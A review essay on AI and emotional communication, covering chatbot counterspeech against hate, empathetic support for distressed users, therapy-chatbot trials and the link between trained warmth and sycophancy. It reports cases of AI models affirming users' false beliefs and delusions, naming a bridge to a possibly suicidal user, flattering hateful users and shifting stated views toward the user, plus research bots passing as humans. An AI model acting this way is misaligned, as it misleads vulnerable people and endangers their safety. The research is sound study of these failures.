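In a conversation, a model can find out what the sender cares about instead of guessing in a single reply. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. In later work by the same researchers, the effect largely disappeared when they told the model not to use facts and evidence,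 so friendliness alone wasn't enough.

Evidence could address some of the claims in the post about immigrants, such as the one about doctor's appointments. A model could ask the sender why they think newcomers take these appointments, and then respond to that reason rather than a general one. In another experiment by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, a similar canvassing conversation with a model improved attitudes toward undocumented immigrants.

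But people in those experiments had agreed to take part and were usually paid, and they reported their own beliefs. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried something similar with Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed for toxicity. The moderators of seven large forums let the researchers contact these users and invite them to a conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT models. About 12 percent responded, and 893 people took part between August 2023 and April 2024.

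The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot or to a comparison group that agreed to take part but had no conversation. Depending on the version, the chatbot told stories, appealed to group norms or encouraged people to reflect on what they had done.

About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent, and some expressed remorse. Roughly a fifth of the conversations included some hostility. Results varied widely between versions of the chatbot, with reflection as high as 38 percent and hostility as low as 11 percent. But no version significantly changed how toxic participants' comments were over the next month.

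Foote and colleagues found that people who had been more hostile before were less likely to have a good conversation. The chatbots may therefore have had good conversations mainly with people who were unlikely to cause trouble again, which would leave little room for improvement. It is also easier to regret a comment in a private chat than to hold back in the next argument. For anyone hoping to reduce hate with a model, this result is more worrying than the one on X, because these people had agreed to talk and could answer back.

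### Helping people write

A model can also help a person write a reply. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired people who disagreed about gun regulation in an online chat. For some pairs, a language model suggested ways for one person to reword a message before sending it, by restating the other's view, acknowledging it or being more polite. The writer could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation as better and showed more respect for the opposing side, but neither side's views on guns changed. People also liked trained canvassers more when they listened well, but were no more persuaded by them.

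*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) describes a tool for answering hateful comments. The user enters the comment and some ideas of their own, and Llama 3.3 offers three drafts to choose from and edit. Ten people first answered three hateful messages by themselves and then the same three with the tool. Other participants rated the replies from 1 to 5.

With the tool, average ratings rose from 3.11 to 3.98 for empathy and from 3.29 to 3.60 for persuasiveness. The gain may partly reflect practice, because everyone used the tool second and on messages they had already answered. The raters also agreed with each other very little. Replies took longer with the tool, averaging 3.9 minutes compared with 2.5 without it.

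Schmidt and Koch instructed the model to put empathy ahead of what the user asked for, and some users didn't like it. One objected to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from" because it wasn't true. A person whose family the sender has just insulted may have good reason to be angry, and a tool that replaces that anger with sympathy for the sender keeps them from expressing it. Other users liked the restraint. One said their own replies on social media were "not really nice" and might reflect badly on the group they belonged to.

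*The role of AI in counterspeech*, from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital technology, suggests that writing tools could be especially useful for people who are unsure of themselves or new to counterspeech. That is plausible, but the results were mixed among Schmidt and Koch's ten participants, only three of whom had written counterspeech before. Four became more willing to post their replies with the tool, and two became less willing.

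### Choosing the better reply

Anyone who runs a tool that drafts replies to hate has to decide what to tell the model and which drafts are good. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit in 36 ways. Almost 4,800 people rated sample replies from seven of those 36.

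Replies did best when the model saw the preceding message in the thread and ten of the sender's earlier comments. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply found these replies more suitable, and more likely to persuade the sender, than replies written from the comment alone. In the experiment on X, Llama 3 saw only the post, so more context might have helped it. But the raters weren't the people being answered, and a sender who notices that a stranger has gone through their old comments may feel spied on.

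Other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. When Cima and colleagues trained the model further on examples of counterspeech or on ordinary Reddit conversations, it often stopped addressing the sender and joined the argument instead. Raters found angry replies less persuasive than others, and very cheerful replies also did poorly.

Automated measures of quality, such as the overlap in wording between the reply and the comment, poorly predicted what people preferred. Their ranking of the seven versions had almost no correlation with the ranking by raters who saw only the comment and the reply (−0.05), and a moderate negative correlation with the ranking by raters who also saw some of the context (−0.43). Language models can't yet reliably replace those raters either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) had 12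 models score 1,400 human-written replies that experts had already scored. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The best result for scoring one reply at a time was 0.19. None of the models did better than chance at judging whether a reply was fit to use without editing. Some gave every reply the same score.

The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. When judging which of two replies made the more coherent argument, OLMo 2 had an agreement score of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 but only 0.21 with the experts. High ratings for a draft from five models may therefore be little better evidence than a high rating from one. Alali and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, most of them from 2024, and earlier research on the same replies found that GPT-4's scores were closer to the experts'.

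### Bots that pass as people

Bär and colleagues posted from accounts that had unisex English names and shared ordinary content. Bilewicz and colleagues bought a Reddit account with an existing history, gave the bot a male username because most users of the men's rights forum were men, and delayed its replies by three to six minutes. One of the researchers also used the account every day to chat about topics such as octopuses and jazz albums. Hemphill and colleagues also gave their accounts a history of harmless comments, which the team typed themselves.

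Bilewicz and colleagues did not tell users they were in an experiment because they wanted conversations to stay natural, and people who know they are being studied may behave better than usual. Bär and colleagues say that their replies were mild and that their university's ethics board approved the study. They also argue that X users accept public replies when they agree to the terms of service. After the experiment, they told users about it and let them withdraw their data.

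Consent is the weakest part of this defence. Someone who joins X accepts that strangers may answer them, but not necessarily that a program posing as a person may do so. Telling them afterwards also can't undo a reply that made them delete a post, though that loss seems minor if the post was a slur.

Bots that pretend to be ordinary users can mislead people about what their community thinks, which matters more than who wrote a message. Bilewicz and colleagues designed their disapproval message to give the impression that other members of the community objected. If a hundred bots tell the person who wrote the immigrant post that the town dislikes such talk, that person learns nothing about what the town thinks. The target's family may take comfort from neighbours who don't exist. Once people find out, they may dismiss the next genuine objection as another bot's.

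Hiding the source also makes the experiments less useful to a platform that plans to disclose its bots. Foote and colleagues invited people to talk to an AI, but the conversations were private. Civilbot carried a label, but its readers were bystanders on a simulated site. None of these studies posted a labelled reply publicly under a real hateful post and compared it with the same reply from an apparent person, so the effect of a labelled reply on the person who wrote the hateful post is largely unknown.

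The sender of a hateful message could easily ignore a bot, since it has no standing in the group, and Munger's experiment suggests that standing matters. But a correction from a machine may be less humiliating than one from a rival, and an argument backed by evidence may be almost as persuasive when labeled as AI-written. In the experiment that Hedrih described, political messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a human one.

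The label limits what a bot can honestly say. A platform's bot couldn't tell the family across the road, "I live here too and I'm glad you came." It could still tell the author of the post about immigrants that the platform doesn't allow attacks on people for where they come from, if that is the rule, or give the surgery's published figures on appointments.

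## What empathy does for people who disclose distress

A language model can't honestly write that it lives in the immigrant family's town and is glad they came. Its reply might still comfort them in other ways, or help the person whose father died, but warm wording doesn't guarantee either. Someone who discloses distress needs something to change afterwards, such as feeling less low the next week or finally calling a doctor.

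An empathetic reply could bring this about in steps. Suppose a friend answers the bereavement message by taking the guilt seriously. The bereaved person feels heard and says more, perhaps that they have hardly slept since the funeral and can't see the point of getting up. The friend realizes this may be more than ordinary grief and suggests seeing a doctor. The bereaved person is more likely to take the advice because the friend has listened. A brisk reply might have ended the conversation before any of this came out.

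Empathy seems to do more to make people feel understood than to make them open up. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to warmer or colder versions of the same language model for four weeks. People who talked to the warmer versions felt more understood by about 10 points out of 100, but were only 2 to 3 points more comfortable sharing personal information and relied on the model's help only 2 to 3 points more. The effect on seeking help elsewhere is the least certain, because people who have told a chatbot everything may feel no need to tell anyone else.

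### Therapists' empathy and their clients' recovery

The largest body of evidence on empathy and recovery comes from psychotherapy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well the client did (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 percent of clients in the top half for therapist empathy would also be in the top half for recovery, compared with 41 percent of the others. The correlation held across types of therapy and problem, though its size varied a lot between studies.

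The correlation between therapists' empathy and clients' recovery doesn't show that empathy causes recovery. An article from BACP, the British counselling association, points out that clients who are improving may rate their therapists more kindly. Clients with milder problems may also be both easier to understand and more likely to recover. People's impressions of a therapist's empathy predicted recovery better than tests of how accurately the therapist read the client, perhaps because feeling understood helps, or perhaps because people who feel better think better of everyone.

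Paraphrasing what a client has said, which therapists call empathic reflection, barely predicts good results in therapy. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found a correlation of about 0.02 between therapists' use of reflections and good results. If paraphrasing helped on its own, clients whose therapists did more of it should have had better results. This matters for language models, which paraphrase in nearly every supportive reply.

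The studies counted reflections without judging how good they were, and the researchers think the skill lies in timing and correction. They describe a therapist who guessed at what lay behind a client's feeling of failure. The client said nothing, sighed deeply, stayed silent for almost nine seconds and then said "no". The therapist had missed two earlier signs of disagreement. The researchers advise being more tentative the further a guess strays from what the client said, watching how the client responds, and withdrawing the guess if it was wrong.

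A text chatbot can't hear a sigh, but it could ask whether it has understood, and notice when someone answers a long, sympathetic paragraph with "I suppose". It gets no chance to do either in a single reply, so experiments on single replies can't test the part of empathy that these therapists consider most important.

### People targeted by hate

The family who read the post about immigrants haven't asked anyone for help, but research on exposure to hate suggests they may need it. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies. In experiments, exposure raised depressive symptoms by 1.1 SD, so a random exposed person would have more symptoms than a random unexposed one about 78 times in 100. This very large effect comes from only two experiments and may shrink when others repeat them. Three correlational studies linked exposure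 to slightly lower life satisfaction (0.19 SD).

Exposure also reduced trust between groups by 0.31 SD in two experiments, especially between targeted groups and the general population. People can suffer these harms without being attacked personally. The review cites research linking people's depression and loneliness to hate aimed at others who share their characteristics.

Surprisingly, exposure to hateful content didn't seem to increase negative emotions about it, or make people who often face it more likely to argue back. Some may be used to it. A target who says nothing under a post may therefore still be hurt and may not be about to defend themselves, which is a reason for someone else to reply.

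Madriaza and colleagues' review covers the harm but not replies to it, so it doesn't show how much a kind reply repairs. The loss of trust does suggest that it matters who sends the reply. A family learns something about their neighbours when one of them writes "I live here too and I'm glad you came", but from a bot's message of support they learn only how somebody set up the bot.

Bergner and colleagues provide some evidence on what support targets of hateful messages want. Their participants felt most heard by the replies that most encouraged them to act. But they rated replies that the researchers gave them, and a family might care more about getting the post taken down than about sympathy.

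### Clinical trials of chatbots

In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built with psychologists and trained on examples of good therapeutic practice. They gave 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating problems unlimited access for four weeks, then four more weeks without prompts to use it. Another 104 people with the same conditions got no access. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by an average of 19 percent among users at risk of eating disorders (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)).

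Those percentages are changes among the users, and some people get better without treatment, so Therabot's effect is the difference between users and the comparison group. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that users did better than people on the waiting list.

Therabot's users also reported as much trust and collaboration as patients usually report with human therapists, and many started conversations unprompted, sometimes in the middle of the night. This is consistent with empathy having helped, but the trial doesn't show how much the warmth contributed, because users also got cognitive behavioural exercises, regular attention and the hope that a new treatment would work, and the comparison group got none of these. The trial supports the treatment as a whole, including a team that read the conversations and was ready to step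 in.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot. The app used solution-focused therapy, which guides people towards a small next step. After three weeks, scores on one depression questionnaire had fallen by 0.47 SD with the app and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT, compared with no chatbot. Neither clearly improved scores for anxiety, well-being or depression on a second questionnaire.

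The therapy technique added no measurable benefit to ordinary conversation, perhaps because much of the benefit comes from being listened to, or because people feel better after doing anything about their problems. A group that talked to a curt chatbot could have distinguished between these explanations. The app may also have looked worse than it was, because only 39 percent of its users completed all the sessions. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a similar effect on depression, of about 0.44 SD compared with information alone, for the early scripted chatbot Woebot. It is doubtful that the two trials are comparable, but if they are, a far more fluent chatbot gave no extra relief.

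*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a nine-week online course for adults with social anxiety. Therapists or OpenAI models wrote weekly feedback on participants' homework. A psychologist checked every draft the models wrote and changed none. The researchers told some participants the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled others, who had consented beforehand to possible deception. Yin and colleagues had also varied the writer and the label separately, but they measured ratings rather than symptoms, which this trial measured. Another group took the course without feedback, and another was put on a waiting list.

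| Comparison after nine weeks | Difference in anxiety score (0 to 68) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any version of the course, compared with waiting | 13.6 lower | 9.3 to 18.0 lower |
| AI feedback, compared with human feedback | 1.2 higher | 3.6 lower to 5.9 higher |
| Told "AI", compared with told "human" | 0.7 lower | 5.5 lower to 4.1 higher |
| Any feedback, compared with none | 1.0 higher | 4.7 lower to 6.6 higher |

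The course helped a great deal, but the feedback made no detectable difference, whether a therapist or a model wrote it. So the trial can't show that a model's feedback is as good as a therapist's, because if feedback did little, good and poor feedback would produce similar results. The trial also stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 people, and barely half of those who got feedback answered the final questionnaire.

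People had rated the treatment as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback, but that preference didn't carry over into their symptoms. The test of the labels was weak, though, because participants told that a human was writing to them were still, on average, unsure whether it was a person or a machine.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting drop in distress after one session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup, compared with only filling in questionnaires. As in the Therabot trial, the effect of sympathy can't be separated from the effects of reframing and attention, because the session combined all three.

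### Loneliness and everyday use

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so outside clinical trials. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, usually a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks either texting another new student they didn't know, chatting with "Sam", a bot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing a one-sentence daily journal entry. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after writing in a journal. But only those who texted a person became less lonely (UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)). Their loneliness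 fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

The more empathetic partner therefore did less to reduce loneliness. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, since students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. But this explanation came after the results, and students who texted a classmate also gained someone they might meet. The experiment can't separate that benefit from the pleasure of being useful. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, cautions that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

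The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best test of warmth because it changed the model's manner and kept everything else the same. The researchers found a pattern in Llama 3.1's internal activations that made it seek a relationship with the user, and they added or subtracted that pattern at five strengths. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100. After a month, they had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny benefit for the average user.

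Attachment still grew. People who talked to a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, even as its advantage in how engaging they found it shrank from 11 points to 4. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version rather than a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters.

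However, the researchers' "warm" pattern brought out humour, claims of lived experience, signs of investment in the user and simulated emotion. A model that only showed understanding, and never claimed lived experience, might create less attachment. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, close to the average of models released in 2025, and the most effusive version put people off.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Everyone in the study used a chatbot,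 so the study can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

### Kind words and missed danger

A reply can sound sympathetic and still miss a possible sign of suicide risk. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested chatbots against standards for good therapy in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. In one test, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about high bridges in New York. A therapy chatbot said it was sorry about the job and named a bridge. A rater might have scored the apology highly for warmth, but a therapist would have asked if the person was thinking of suicide.

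Moore and colleagues also gave models descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked questions such as whether they would want to work closely with them. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer and larger models did no better than older ones. A model could reply gently to someone with schizophrenia but advise keeping a distance when asked about the same person as a stranger. It is unclear how often such attitudes show in ordinary conversations.

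Even a reply that recognises danger may leave the person no safer. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and later died. One case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but it does show how disclosing more, which most studies of empathy count as a success, can fail to bring help when the listener can't visit or phone anyone.

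### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has published estimates of how often sensitive conversations happen and how its models handle them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company used automated graders to compare an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version, and psychiatrists and psychologists to compare it with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Weekly users showing signs of it (%) | August GPT-5: answers that met OpenAI's standard (%) | Updated GPT-5: answers that met it (%) | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians (%) |
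|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 27 | 92 | 39 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15 | 77 | 91 | 52 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15 | 50 | 97 | 42 |

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported more than a billion weekly users. If the small shares from 2025 still hold, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The automated scores improved greatly, but they are based on OpenAI's own definition of a good answer. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so the remaining 9 percent failure rate on suicide isn't the rate in everyday use. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 52 percent fewer bad answers than GPT-4o gave on hard cases. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so some of the remaining bad answers are a matter of professional opinion.

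OpenAI has since tried to involve people who can act on what users disclose. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use and tests that simulate long conversations. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults choose someone for the company to notify. ChatGPT also now uses "safety summaries", which OpenAI hopes will catch warning signs that build up over several conversations. This could help when a user mentions losing a job on Monday and asks about bridges on Thursday.

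Because signs of suicidal intent are rare, even an accurate detector can send many false alerts. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show such signs. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would raise 1,350 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so more than two in five messages to parents would be mistaken. A stricter detector would send fewer false alerts but miss more people in danger, a trade-off OpenAI acknowledges.

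Reports describe failures in ChatGPT's safeguards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the teen suicide warnings hadn't reached parents. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small OpenAI team that reads the most disturbing chats can't keep up with them.

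Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, so MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 clinicians, also covers ordinary worries. Those earlier tests would have missed the bereavement message, whose author needs a careful answer even though they aren't in obvious danger.

### The dispute over reliance

People who welcome emotional support from chatbots point to how little other support there is. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available mental health provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits average more than three months. Almost 75 percent of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment. Someone awake with grief at night can't call a clinic and may not want to wake a friend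 again.

Desmond Ong, however, worries about "emotional offloading". People who turn to a chatbot whenever they are upset may never learn to handle distress themselves, just as students who let one write every essay may never learn to write. This may be especially serious for adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because it pushes people to look for company, and a chatbot that relieves it may also remove that motivation (Association for Psychological Science).

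The two sides of the debate over chatbot comfort mostly have different people in mind. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, any comfort a chatbot gives is a gain, but someone who uses it instead of calling a sister loses her company. The loneliness experiment at the University of British Columbia shows that this loss can matter, because students did better with another student than with a supportive bot. But the experiment provided the other student, whereas a widower in a village may have no such companion available. None of these trials recruited people because they had nobody to talk to.

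The evidence that chatbots weaken people's social ties is limited. Kirk and colleagues found no loss of social connection after a month, although social skills might take years to fade. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared people who actively used AI for social and emotional purposes with people who used it as usual. The active users reported an 18 percent rise in feelings of withdrawal. The usual-use group reported an 18 percent rise in failing to cut down, which the active users did not. Its authors also think emotional use may improve people's social relationships. Because both groups showed signs of dependence and there may also be a benefit, the study is not strong evidence either way.

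For now, the case for chatbots is strongest for people who have symptoms, get no other treatment and use a program that clinicians supervise. It is weakest for someone who is lonely but has no symptoms and could text a classmate. For teenagers, I'd want far longer trials before being reassured by a four-week study of adults.

Developers can also try to make a chatbot encourage its users to connect with other people. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond warmly to a user who prefers it to real people, and then to say that it is meant to add to what people offer. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, prompts its users to contact their families.

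### Helping people support each other

A model can also help a person write supportive messages. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a randomised trial on a platform where people support each other by text, in which a model suggested improvements to the supporters' messages. They report that the resulting conversations were 19.6 percent more empathic.

This arrangement answers several objections, because the person in distress still has a human who can write again tomorrow and who has chosen to spend time on them. But the gain was in how empathic the conversations were, and the loneliness experiment and the trial by Kirk and colleagues both suggest that such a gain does not necessarily improve how people feel weeks later. Recipients may also value a message less if they suspect a model helped write it, as Rubin and colleagues found.

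Relying on a model's suggestions could affect the supporters too. A volunteer who accepts every suggestion might send better messages without getting better at listening, and then struggle when someone phones instead of typing. Researchers could test this by turning the suggestions off after a few months and comparing those volunteers' messages with messages from volunteers who never had suggestions.

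## When a warm reply endorses something false or harmful

A volunteer who borrows a model's wording can still notice when the other person says something cruel or untrue, and decide not to go along with it. When a chatbot replies directly, nobody checks the reply before it is sent. If the author of the post about immigrants typed it to a chatbot instead of putting it on the town's page, the chatbot would receive a message from an unhappy person who wants to feel understood, much like the bereavement message. If its developers trained it to make people feel understood, it will tend to do that for both people, leaving the author of the post surer that you can't trust immigrants.

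The same habit is dangerous for people who are losing touch with reality. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes conversations in which users were frightened by what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. Relatives who read the exchanges said that users had come to treat everyday supportive phrases as evidence for their interpretation. Mark Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that a model "only has the information you feed it". A friend might know things the user leaves out, such as that the doctor's surgery turned everyone away that week or that the user has been ill before.

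### Feelings and claims

Validating a feeling can differ by only a few words from endorsing the belief behind it.

| What the person believes | A reply that accepts the feeling | A reply that also accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants take the doctor's appointments. | "It's maddening not to be able to see a doctor." | "It's maddening that they take all the appointments." |
| A visit would have saved my father. | "I can see why that weekend keeps coming back to you." | "It must be awful to know you could have saved him." |
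| The man on the radio is sending me messages. | "That sounds frightening." | "It must be frightening that he keeps contacting you." |

A reader scoring these replies for perceived empathy might well prefer the right-hand column, because its writer sounds entirely on the sender's side. Models paraphrase the sender in nearly every supportive reply, which makes it easy to endorse a false claim by accident. "They take all the appointments" is a fair summary of what the sender wrote, but without "you feel that" in front of it, it becomes the model's own claim. "It makes sense that you feel that way" is ambiguous, because the sender can take it to cover both anger at a fully booked doctor's surgery, which makes sense, and distrust of a whole group, which doesn't.

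### Making a model warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then further trained (fine-tuned) five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories.

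The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher. The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both to the questions.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
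| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model says it is sorry and agrees. Another example is more dangerous: most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call it an interesting response. The abstract reports that error rates rise by 10 to 30 percentage points, which fits the harder conditions better than the average.

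The message about immigrants combines an upset user with a doubtful belief. This is roughly the combination that produced the most errors in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, though they didn't test hateful messages.

Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

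Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing may learn to link warmth with giving way. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, which could make a model too agreeable even if nobody meant to make it warm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. The researchers cite this as a sign that the trade-off already affects products. The incident shows that a leading developer can release a sycophantic model by accident, but not how much warmth contributed.

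### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. This suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors, although a concise style may simply suit factual questions.

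Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control by fine-tuning models on the original conversations without changing the tone. Accuracy often still fell. A small Llama model's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 39 to 25 percent after training on the unchanged conversations, but was 41 percent after training on the warm ones. They conclude that the training data caused much of the decline, because long chats prepare models poorly for short factual questions.

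The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations and fine-tuned only small models, which may lose skills faster. In the earlier experiment, training on the same conversations in a cold style did little harm, so the warm style is still the most likely cause of the damage there.

Shi and colleagues next tried to get both qualities at once. They collected 4,803 examples closer to the tasks in their tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. In one set, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and safety, firm for users seeking agreement, and warm for people who needed support. Most scores held up much better than before. They also tested each model's honesty by pressing it to contradict beliefs it had stated.

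| Model | Honest answers before training (%) | After training to be warm throughout (%) | After training to match tone to subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Even in a paper meant to defend empathy, constant warmth made all three models less honest. All three did better when their tone matched the subject, though this also lowered Llama's score on a coding test by 11 points. The tone-matched Llama was still sycophantic on most questions that invite a model to side with the user's opinion, and avoided doing so only 9.6 percent of the time, up from 3.7 percent. When the researchers rewarded one model mainly for empathy, it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts, though this was a single training run.

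Anyone who can't retrain a model can get part of the benefit by instructing it carefully. GPT-4o-mini answered 73 percent of trivia questions correctly with a plain instruction, and 62 percent when told to be warm throughout. It did best when told to reserve empathy for emotional messages.

A model can be both warm and accurate, but developers can't expect it to stay accurate if they reward only warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. This would suit the bereavement message, because a therapist can take the guilt seriously without agreeing that a visit would have saved the father.

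### Kindness to people who hate

Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same messages under 65 different user identities, some of them hateful. In a related test, they adapted a Reddit post by a young man who had a job, a family and friends but felt that everything was pointless, and added that he was a Nazi. With no special instructions, GPT-3.5 told him that such doubts were natural and then condemned Nazism. When the researchers told it to respond empathetically, it sympathized with him but did not condemn Nazism.

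They also told GPT-3.5 to act as an empathetic mental health chatbot for users who felt low and wanted a compliment. It was as warm to an anti-Muslim user as to a Muslim one, and it told a homophobic user that it admired their honesty. These examples come from single runs, so they show that a chatbot can respond this way but not how often it does. Both models are also long out of date.

Newer systems do better when the user sympathises with Nazism. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In each conversation the user revealed an opinion through small talk, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. Every system condemned Nazism as firmly to a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period as to a neutral user. But these users asked for a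 judgement, whereas Cuadra's unhappy Nazi user asked for comfort, and a model might still not address Nazism if nobody raises it.

The systems were less firm on other subjects:

- On climate change, five of them stuck closely to the scientific consensus whenever they took a position. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it knew nothing about the user, and 6.8 with a strong sceptic.
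- On abortion, where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones.
- On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system moved towards the user's taste.

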